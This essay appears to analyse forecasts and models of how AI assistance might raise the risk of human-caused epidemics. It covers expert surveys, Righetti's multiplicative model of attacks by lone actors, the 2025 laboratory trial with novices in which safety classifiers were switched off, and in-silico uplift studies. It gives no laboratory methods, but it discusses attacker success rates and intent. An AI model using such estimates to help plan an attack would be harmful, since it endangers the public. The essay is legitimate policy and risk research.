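That conclusion is fair, but respondents may also have overestimated the virologists. To forecast the date, they had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well the best team of virologists would do, and the researchers did not compare AI with the team until after the survey. Someone who expected the best team to answer 70% of the questions correctly had good reason to think that AI would need several more years. The experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, which suggests that the score AI had to match may have been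 much lower. Nearly all the respondents were also surprised by the same result, so their errors shouldn't count as dozens of separate failures.

### Whether the risk is now 1.5%

A model has passed the test, and the median expert said that the risk would be 1.5% if one did. The obvious conclusion is that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Nothing in the dates rules this out for 2028. The scenario allowed models until early 2026 to achieve the result, and o3 did so about a year earlier. (The survey did not cover 2026 or 2027, when people would have had less time to make use of the capability.)

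The conclusion is also doubtful because the respondents may have pictured a team that answered most of the test's questions correctly. If so, their 1.5% estimate was for a capability greater than o3's. Leading models have since scored well above individual expert virologists on the test, which weakens this objection, but it still applies to the claim that o3 itself raised the risk to 1.5%.

Respondents may also have treated the test as a sign of wider progress. Most expected AI not to pass it until the 2030s. If they had to imagine a pass by early 2026, they could reasonably have inferred that AI was years ahead of their expectations in everything else, including planning, laboratory automation and the design of pathogens. The 1.5% would then mostly be a forecast for a world with much more advanced AI in 2028.

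A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a respondent considered two possible futures. In the fast one, AI improves rapidly in every respect and the risk in 2028 is 2%. In the slow one, the risk is 0.2%. An overall forecast of 0.3% means that the respondent gave the fast future a probability of about 5.6%, because

0.056 × 2% + 0.944 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%.

To reach 1.5% after learning that a model had passed, the respondent would have to raise the probability of the fast future to about 72%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass would have to be about 44 times as likely in the fast future as in the slow one. If a pass is only five times as likely, the probability of the fast future rises to 23% and the risk to about 0.6%. In either case, the estimate rises because the respondent now thinks the fast future is more likely,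 not because the test result itself causes harm. The result is weaker evidence if models can pass the test without improving much at anything else.

A conditional forecast applies only to someone who learns that the condition is true and learns nothing else relevant, and people have learned other things since the survey. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, a different panel gave a median of 0.3% for almost the same event, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The panel lowered its median slightly after a laboratory trial in which models did not measurably help novices. If those forecasters had accepted that passing the test meant a risk of 1.5%, their initial median should have been much higher. They may not have known about o3's result, or they may have thought the test less important than the first panel did.

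Access also complicates the inference, because the scenario described what AI could do and left respondents to assume who could use it. OpenAI did not publish o3's weights, so people could use the model only through hosted services. A respondent who imagined an open-weight model with the same score was considering a more dangerous situation.

Accepting all of these objections too readily is risky. Conditional forecasts are useful because people commit to them before they know the result. Once a capability has arrived and nothing terrible has happened, it is easy to think of reasons why it never mattered. The respondents said beforehand that a result like this would worry them, and it came sooner than they predicted, which should increase their concern.

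The early result is a good reason to think the panel's 0.3% was too low given what its members believed, but a weak reason to replace it with 1.5%. If the example with two futures is roughly right, a figure between 0.3% and 1.5% would fit those beliefs better. Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive, said that near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic, but he did not claim that the risk had reached a particular level.

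### What a median hides

"The median expert" refers to the middle answer when all the answers are put in order of size. The median can hide wide disagreement. The panel of Parry and colleagues also had a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of its members gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 200. The disagreement was also lopsided, since the lower threshold is a sixtieth of the median and the upper one is only about three times the median.

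Suppose five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%, but their average is about 1.3%. If the most worried forecaster gives 20% instead of 5%, the average rises to 4.3% and the median stays the same. The median therefore protects well against one careless or extreme answer, but it does not reflect how worried the most worried people are, even if they have good reasons.

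Which number is more useful depends on the decision. A government that thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the average to calculate expected deaths, because a small chance that the pessimists are right can account for most of the expected harm. In the panel of Parry and colleagues, the quartiles alone imply an average of at least about 0.33%, and it could be several times that. But the average is unreliable when it depends on the answers of two or three people. In Lugar's survey, very high answers from some respondents pulled up the averages.

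Comparing medians across scenarios creates another problem. The experts' median rose fivefold, but this doesn't mean that a typical expert multiplied their forecast by five. Suppose there are three experts, whose forecasts change as follows if AI matches the virologists:

- from 0.01% to 1.5%;
- from 0.3% to 0.3%;
- from 1% to 2%.

In this example, the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, as it did in the survey. Yet one expert multiplied their estimate by 150, one didn't change it and one doubled it, so the median multiple is two. Estimating how much a typical expert thinks AI increases the risk requires the change in each person's answers, which may be larger or smaller than the change in the medians.

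The Institute's chart of the capability scenarios includes 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These show how much the median might change if the Institute had drawn a different sample of similar experts. They don't show the range of expert opinion or the range in which the true risk probably lies. With 46 answers, a standard interval for the median extends from about the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st, so it excludes the most optimistic and most pessimistic thirds of the panel. If the experts share a misunderstanding of AI, the median can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

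### Closed weights, safeguards and screening

For the two influenza scenarios, the Institute asked the experts how two precautions would change the risk. The first would require frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests. With both precautions in place, the median estimate in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, and the risk in the 10% scenario fell close to baseline.

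The Forecasting Research Institute's list of key findings mentions only safeguards against jailbreaking and mandatory screening, but the 0.4% estimate also assumes that developers keep the weights of their strongest models closed, a condition the institute describes further down. The estimate is therefore not evidence that the experts expected the first two measures to be enough if developers went on publishing those weights. Closed weights may be an essential part of the package, since safeguards can't be enforced on published weights.

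The precautions cut the total risk by about two thirds. They also removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%. The second calculation assumes that the precautions would reduce only the risk from AI, which is unlikely, because screening would also stop some people who had never used a language model. If the precautions would lower the risk to 0.2% in a world without the new capability, AI would be responsible for the other 0.2 points of the 0.4%, and the precautions would have removed about 79% of the added risk. The result is still encouraging, but "close to baseline" suggests that the precautions almost cancelled the effect of AI, when they may partly have made up for it by reducing other risks.

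The combined forecast also doesn't separate the effects of the two precautions. If they work independently and don't affect the baseline, the share of the added risk that one leaves, multiplied by the share that the other leaves, must equal about 0.105, the share that remains with both. Many pairs of numbers fit. If the precautions are equally effective, each one alone removes about 68% of the added risk and leaves a total risk of about 0.6%. If one removes 80%, the other needs to remove only 47%, and the total risk is about 0.5% with only the first and 0.8% with only the second. A government that could adopt only one would need to know which removes more risk. The restrictions on models and the screening may also not be independent. For example, a model that refuses to help someone evade screening makes the screening more effective.

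The wording of the scenario allows two readings. The Institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and then to assume that safeguards were added to models. On a literal reading, these people can already make the virus, so stopping a model from teaching them would not help. Most experts presumably took the scenario to mean that AI could enable them if nothing prevented it. Anyone who read it literally would have attributed little of the reduction to the model restrictions and most of it to screening.

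The experts also had to imagine how well the precautions would work. Many biosecurity specialists do work close to screening, but predicting how long safeguards can withstand determined users means forecasting AI, which this panel had done poorly. Requiring closed weights would probably help less if capable open-weight models were already available when the requirement began. The forecasts are best read as what experts expect if countries actually adopt and enforce the precautions.

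Some of the reduction in the forecasts may not come from the precautions themselves. If major economies all require screening and closed weights, their governments probably take biological risks seriously in other ways too, for example by policing laboratories better or detecting outbreaks sooner. An expert who thought of this would give a lower forecast than the precautions alone justify, while one who thought governments would act only after a frightening incident might give a higher one.

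## A numerical model of attacks by lone actors

In a report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, Righetti estimates the risk from lone actors by multiplying six numbers. Readers can dispute each one, whereas a forecaster can give a probability such as 0.3% without explaining how it breaks down. Righetti counts a group of up to five people as a lone actor if they take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

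### The six numbers and the evidence for them

The model is a single product:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A stands for the people with the training and money to try, L for success in a laboratory, O for success outside the laboratory, R for attempts in a given year, E for escalation into an epidemic, and D for deaths. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with a doctorate in wet-lab biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

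The evidence is best for A. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 (the number of earlier graduating classes, reduced to allow for smaller classes and outdated skills), by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the estimate to the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after considering private estimates. The same method gives about 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

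L is much less certain. When he wrote, he knew of no public experiment on how well untrained people do this kind of laboratory work. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. He therefore relied partly on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

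Most people would give up before then. Using records of terrorist plots, forecasts and even studies of dieting, Righetti estimates that the number still trying halves whenever the time doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. So 16% would stop between three and six months, 8% between six months and a year, and 8% later. Combined with the survey's answers, this gives an average success rate of

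0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 0.97%.

He uses 1%, and the few who persist for a year account for nearly 60% of it. For people with doctorates, he uses 20%. That is above the 11% he derives from the survey but well below the 55–75% that 12 experts gave for highly skilled individuals in an earlier assessment.

He estimates O from how often people have failed at comparable crimes. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. This and similar comparisons suggest a success rate of about 20% for people in general. He adjusts that rate upwards because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average.

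The value of E comes from three rough judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose correctly, and an 80% chance that the virus would then spread. Their product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check it. He bases D on the death tolls of natural pandemics and estimates it at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

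### The calculation with and without AI

The AI scenario assumes that models pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial with 100 science graduates, access to the best models raises by ten percentage points the share who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, science graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

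Righetti then changes L and R. Where the table has two values, the second is for the AI scenario. The number of capable people and the number of attacks follow from the other rows.

| | Wet-lab doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside one (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
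| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try in a year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year by capable people | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Adding the last row gives 0.0081 attacks a year at baseline (one every 123 years) and 0.0568 with AI (one every 18 years). If each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with AI.

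The planning test has no visible effect on these numbers because Righetti keeps O the same. He reasons that AI would help less talented people through the laboratory stage and that they would be more likely to fail afterwards, but he assumes that help with planning would roughly cancel this out.

His summary mislabels O. It describes O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", with 67% for people with doctorates. In the body of the report, O is a success rate, and he explains that he gave this group a higher figure because they would cope better with the obstacles. Someone who took the summary's percentages literally would get almost the right answer at baseline (0.17%), but a less accurate one with AI (2.4%). For the two less trained groups, O is 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. At 50%, the AI estimate would be about 2.0%.

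### Why the totals do not match

Even with the right label, the rounded numbers in the table don't multiply to Righetti's totals. They give 124,000 capable people at baseline, while he reports 89,000. Multiplying his 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, while he reports 2,000.

The reason is that he gives each parameter a range rather than a single value and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every parameter, multiplies them and repeats the process 100,000 times. The headline figures are the medians of the results. The 5th and 95th percentiles give 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI.

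Most of his distributions are lognormal or close to it, so they have a long tail of high values and an average well above the median. A lognormal distribution with 90% of its values between 100,000 and 10 million deaths has a median of one million and an average of about 2.7 million. His 2.5 million is therefore close to an average, while his result of 2,000 is a median. Multiplying 0.15% by the median of one million deaths gives 1,500, which is much closer to his result.

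Righetti reports 2,000 "expected deaths" a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI, but these figures are medians, whereas an expected value is a mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, their published ranges imply means about four times as high, or around 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The same calculation gives mean probabilities of about 0.35% a year at baseline and 2.6% with AI. His baseline probability then no longer looks lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%, although the two define the event differently.

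*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar combination of expert judgement and simulation. Experts estimate each step of an attack using a version of the Delphi method. Analysts then fit a distribution to each estimate and simulate the whole attack. Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks, where AI is already raising the risk. They argue that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong than a warning that AI will "significantly" increase a risk, and that dividing an attack into steps shows where better evidence would help most.

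A simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through the multiplication, but it can't make the inputs more accurate. In Murray and colleagues' method, experts supply the inputs. Righetti instead chose the central values and ranges himself after consulting experts and surveys, then asked reviewers for their own numbers.

### Changing one number at a time

The trial in the AI scenario would measure only the success rate of science graduates. Raising that rate alone from 1% to 11% increases the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Adding the gains that Righetti assumes for the other two groups brings it to 0.69%. The rest of the increase, to 1.14%, comes from his assumption that twice as many people without doctorates would try once they had a better chance of succeeding. A positive trial result would therefore directly support about a third of the total increase, and almost half depends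 on a guess about how potential terrorists would respond.

The next table shows how much the result changes when one parameter goes from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% range and the others stay at their central values. He gives no separate ranges for intent in the AI scenario, so the table varies it tenfold in each direction, as at baseline.

| Parameter changed | Range | Baseline result | Result with AI |
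|---|---|---|---|
| People with wet-lab doctorates | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07–0.36% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Science graduates | 10 to 40 million | 0.15–0.19% | 0.8–1.8% |
| Intent among people with doctorates | Ten times lower or higher | 0.05–1.25% | 0.9–3.3% |
| Intent among science graduates | Ten times lower or higher | 0.13–0.44% | 0.5–7.3% |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.08–0.32% | 0.6–2.3% |

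Intent matters most in both scenarios, but for different groups. At baseline, people with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk, although there are only 150,000 of them, and doubling the number of science graduates barely changes the total. With AI, science graduates account for 60% of the risk, and doubling their number raises the total from 1.1% to 1.8%. AI coaching would therefore change which people are dangerous as well as how many. A policy focused on vetting professional virologists would cover most of the risk at baseline but about a fifth of it with AI.

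In Righetti's simulations, raising both science graduates' laboratory success and their intent can increase deaths far more than raising either alone. With laboratory success raised to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. With intent raised to one in a million, about 33 times his central value, it stays below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000.

He also considers a scenario in which AI helps people identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median rises from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because he assumes the average epidemic would be four times as deadly.

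### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They read a draft, spent about five hours estimating every parameter themselves, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the product of their estimates. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

The reviewers' median probability was 0.1% a year at baseline (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (range 0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. In the report's online summary, Righetti gives the increase as from 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches the reviewers' medians and not his own figures in the full report.

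This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning before they gave their own, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have just read. He did choose experts whose published views differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, whose views he didn't know beforehand. Some of the reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap, so they didn't simply copy him, and they disagreed a lot despite their similar medians.

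The experts also expected AI to have a smaller effect than he did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a factor of less than five, while his rose by a factor of 11. They thought the probability would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while he thought it would rise sevenfold.

### The record of past attacks

Biological terrorism killed nine people worldwide between 1970 and 2019, according to a review that Righetti cites. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused five of those deaths, and the main suspect was an American anthrax researcher. Terrorists have never successfully used a contagious pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times to produce biological weapons and turned to the nerve agent sarin.

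These cases suggest that attacks are difficult even for a rich organisation, but they are weaker evidence of how many people would try if attacks were easier. To estimate this number, Righetti starts with 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals sought a biological agent other than a toxin. He assumes that half of these people had a science degree. That gives 6.5 people among 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 people per million graduates a year. Most of the 13 may have had no interest in an epidemic, which would make the rate too high, but he expects unrecorded cases to offset this.

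His other main comparison is with plots to assassinate US presidents. The body of the report gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, and his central value of 0.03 lies between this and the 0.01. But the 0.1 seems to be a mistake, because an appendix divides the same 32 plots by about 175 million adults over the whole period since the Second World War and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. That rate is 0.0025 per million, about 30 times lower.

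The appendix also ends with an overall estimate of intent much lower than the model's, a one in a billion chance (0.001 per million) that a person would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year. If both groups without doctorates had this level of intent, and AI doubled it as before, the annual probability would be 0.12% at baseline and 0.28% with AI. The baseline hardly changes because it depends on people with doctorates, but AI would then slightly more than double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

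The model also implies that about 2.6 people a year worldwide spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack, a figure that comes from multiplying the number of people in each group by their assumed intent. Over 30 years that is nearly 80 people, most of whom would fail. The database lists 13 people who sought any biological agent other than a toxin. A separate review of organisations for Righetti's report found only two or three since 1970 that would probably have pursued a pandemic if the technology had been available. Either most attempts go unnoticed, or the assumed intent is too high.

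Many attempts probably go unnoticed, since people who give up after a few weeks leave little trace and police don't publicise every case. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions exceeds ten a year. The specialists' figure is unverified and ricin is not a virus, so this example shows that attempts involving viruses could be undercounted, but not by how much.

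Surveys are no more reliable on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated that about one in 100,000 trained specialists would spend a month working on an epidemic weapon in 2026. With Righetti's other baseline numbers, this implies a 4% annual chance of an epidemic, more than ten times the panel's own estimate for all human-caused epidemics combined. He is right to give the survey little weight here, but the most influential parameter then depends on a handful of cases and his own judgement.

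### Few people want a pandemic, and fewer persist

Many XPT participants doubted that anyone would want a weapon that spreads out of control. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and there is no sign that COVID-19 made either group more interested in biological weapons. An attacker would also have to keep working on such a weapon for months, and someone angry enough to want mass death may lack the patience for a year of failed experiments.

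The counterargument is that this record describes groups, while the model is about lone actors, who have fewer allies to protect. Some apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist writers have openly welcomed the idea of a disease that reduces the human population. Motives can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and one widely reported attempt at biological terrorism could inspire others. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed considered the motive exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

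His estimates also already account for both parts of the objection. He puts intent among science graduates at one in 33 million a year, and his laboratory success rate allows for people who give up. AI could raise that success rate by shortening the work. In his illustration, ten people want to build a weapon, but eight would give up after one month and only two would continue for three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts with a combined chance of 50%. The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If AI makes it possible to fit all three attempts into one month, the expected number rises to 5 without anyone working for longer.

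But the AI estimate doesn't apply this reasoning consistently. The 11% success rate comes from a hypothetical trial whose participants receive money to succeed and have three months in which to do it. By Righetti's own estimate, only about a third of real attackers would last that long. If AI added ten percentage points to the chance of success at three, six and twelve months, and did nothing for people who stop earlier, the average success rate for science graduates would be

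0.16 × 10.8% + 0.08 × 13.5% + 0.08 × 17% ≈ 4.2%.

Replacing 11% with that figure lowers the annual probability in the AI scenario from 1.14% to about 0.7%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%. The probability would be higher if AI also let some people succeed within a month or two, or if early progress encouraged more of them to continue. A trial could test whether AI speeds up success by recording when participants succeed. The effect of early progress on persistence is harder to study, because volunteers in a supervised laboratory have different reasons to persist from attackers.

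The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a smaller increase than sevenfold, especially if intent outside the small group of trained biologists is as rare as the appendix suggests. But even with both corrections, today's risk would still roughly double, because Righetti assumes that people with doctorates would become twice as likely to succeed.

### States, groups and accidents

The model's limit of five people excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the only strong case of interest in a pandemic found in the review of organisations. Groups as large as Aum can divide the work among specialists and continue when one member gives up, so neither the laboratory success rate nor the estimate of persistence applies to them. The model also excludes states. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of people in the 1970s, far more than all biological terrorists have killed since.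 AI might help large groups and states differently from novices, for instance by solving research problems rather than teaching basic skills.

Accidents need a different model because their probability depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how carefully they work. A model of lone attackers would exclude events like the 1977 influenza pandemic, which many scientists believe began with a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident.

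Righetti also leaves out attacks with agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. He suggests that his estimates may be better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. His estimates do cover only some of the threats, but the risk from lone actors could still be well below his figure of 1.0% if intent is rarer than he assumes.

Finally, the AI scenario has no safeguards. The models in the imagined trial answer dangerous questions, and the calculation assumes that everyone in all three groups gets the same help from them. If only half of potential attackers had access to the models, and they were otherwise no different from the rest, the annual probability would be about 0.65% instead of 1.14%. In practice, the people most determined to cause an epidemic would probably also try hardest to get access, so denying access to half of potential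 attackers would probably reduce the risk by less.

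## The laboratory trial of 2025 and how forecasters revised their estimates

Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold only if AI helps many more untrained people make a virus in a laboratory, and he had to imagine a trial to test this. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a real trial with 153 novices. Righetti is one of two senior authors on the resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

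Most earlier experiments had tested planning on paper. In 2024, for example, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND compared attack plans written with and without a language model and found no significant difference in quality. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that controlled studies of this kind found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what the internet already offered. The models tested were much weaker than those of 2025, and a written plan can't show whether its author could do the physical work. The few hands-on studies before Active Site's had ten participants or fewer.

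### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, so they knew more science than the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, so that the groups would not differ in training.

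The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. They received safety training but no other instruction. For each task they knew only the goal, and they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success.

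The trial had five tasks. Two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a test of measuring RNA. In the other three, participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. These three were the core of the trial because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires similar skills.

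| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded in cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

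When the researchers divided the tasks into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of 22, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) Models therefore seem to have helped people get started and get further, but this rarely led to a finished result within eight weeks.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

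Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 in the group with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on the test the researchers used. Ten successes, twice as many as without models, would not have been enough. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with models having doubled a novice's chances.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability, and uses the tasks where many people succeeded to inform the estimates for those where few did. They estimate that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

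These estimates are above 1, even though fewer people with models completed the core tasks, because results on the other tasks raise them. Combining the tasks is reasonable if models help about equally with all of them. It is less reasonable if models help with cell culture but mislead people about DNA, because completing the sequence requires success at both. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

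The trial is better at ruling out large effects. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about ten percentage points worse with models to about seven points better. In Righetti's AI scenario, models raise science graduates' success by ten points, which is above that range. His imagined trial lasts three months and involves a virus as complex as influenza, so the comparison isn't exact, but models from mid-2025 probably did not help novices that much.

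If models instead multiply the laboratory success of both groups without doctorates by 1.42 and change nothing else in his calculation, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. Even at the top of the interval, 2.62, it rises only to 0.23%, because people with doctorates account for most of his baseline risk and the trial's results don't apply to them.

### Predictions before the results

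Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's main outcome before anyone knew it. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

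The superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. But when Parry and colleagues redrew the sample at random many times, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the draws. Of the 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

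The virologists mainly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. Their medians imply that models would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that success would double. The researchers later estimated that models multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32, so the virologists may have judged the relative effect of AI quite well. Perhaps they overestimated the novices because they were thinking of the students they usually see, who have somebody to show them what to do.

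Most forecasters overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, most respondents had instead underestimated AI, which they thought was years away from matching the best virologists on a written test when it had already done so. Someone who corrects only for that underestimate will overestimate the risk.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

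Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This is a small change, given that the median forecaster had expected 27% of people with models to succeed and only 5.2% did. One reason may be that people with no laboratory experience account for only part of the risk, since the outbreak could also begin with an accident, a state programme or a trained biologist. Some forecasters may also have reasoned that models would improve by 2028, so a trial from 2025 provided little evidence about that year.

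The second survey also showed forecasters one another's answers, so the trial's results may not explain the whole change. A forecaster who had given 0.005% and saw that most others were far higher might well have raised their estimate. The range of answers narrowed considerably between the surveys, but people often move towards a group's view once they know it, so the narrowing doesn't mean that the trial settled the disagreement.

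Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The panel's median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if only 5% of participants succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without them (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

Each additional ten percentage points of success therefore adds about 0.2 points of risk. A line through the first two answers reaches 0.2% when nobody succeeds, which suggests that the forecasters attributed about two thirds of the 0.3% to causes that don't depend on novices. This is only a rough reading, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's forecasts should be. For example, the panel's overall forecast after the trial was 0.2%, which is even lower than the 0.3% it gave for a repeat in which models didn't help. It would be a mistake for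 a single forecaster to give both numbers.

Righetti's calculation gives similar multiples. If the two groups without doctorates succeed in the laboratory five times as often and nothing else changes, his estimate of the annual probability about doubles, from 0.16% to 0.33%. If they succeed ten times as often, it rises to 0.54%, or 3.3 times the baseline. The forecasters' estimate for 50% success is 4.3 times their baseline. The two estimates concern different events, but both imply that risk rises proportionally much less than novices' skill.

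The panel considered a large uplift unlikely in the near future. Its median forecast of the success rate for people with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, half of the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. They agreed with one another more closely than anyone could predict the result, because in a group of 77 people with a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about three percentage points.

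### The same generation of models on a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities got a very different result with similar models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with models or without them. Across all the problems, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

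Experts had results on four of the tests, and novices with models beat them on three. However, the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Both groups' scores were also low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives an average of 28% for novices with models on the Virology Capabilities Test and 22% for experts.

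Scale AI says the result shows that a language model can sometimes approximate years of biology study within hours. This is fair for some written problems, but the laboratory trial is a reason not to extend the claim to practical work. Both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, so better AI can't explain why their results differ.

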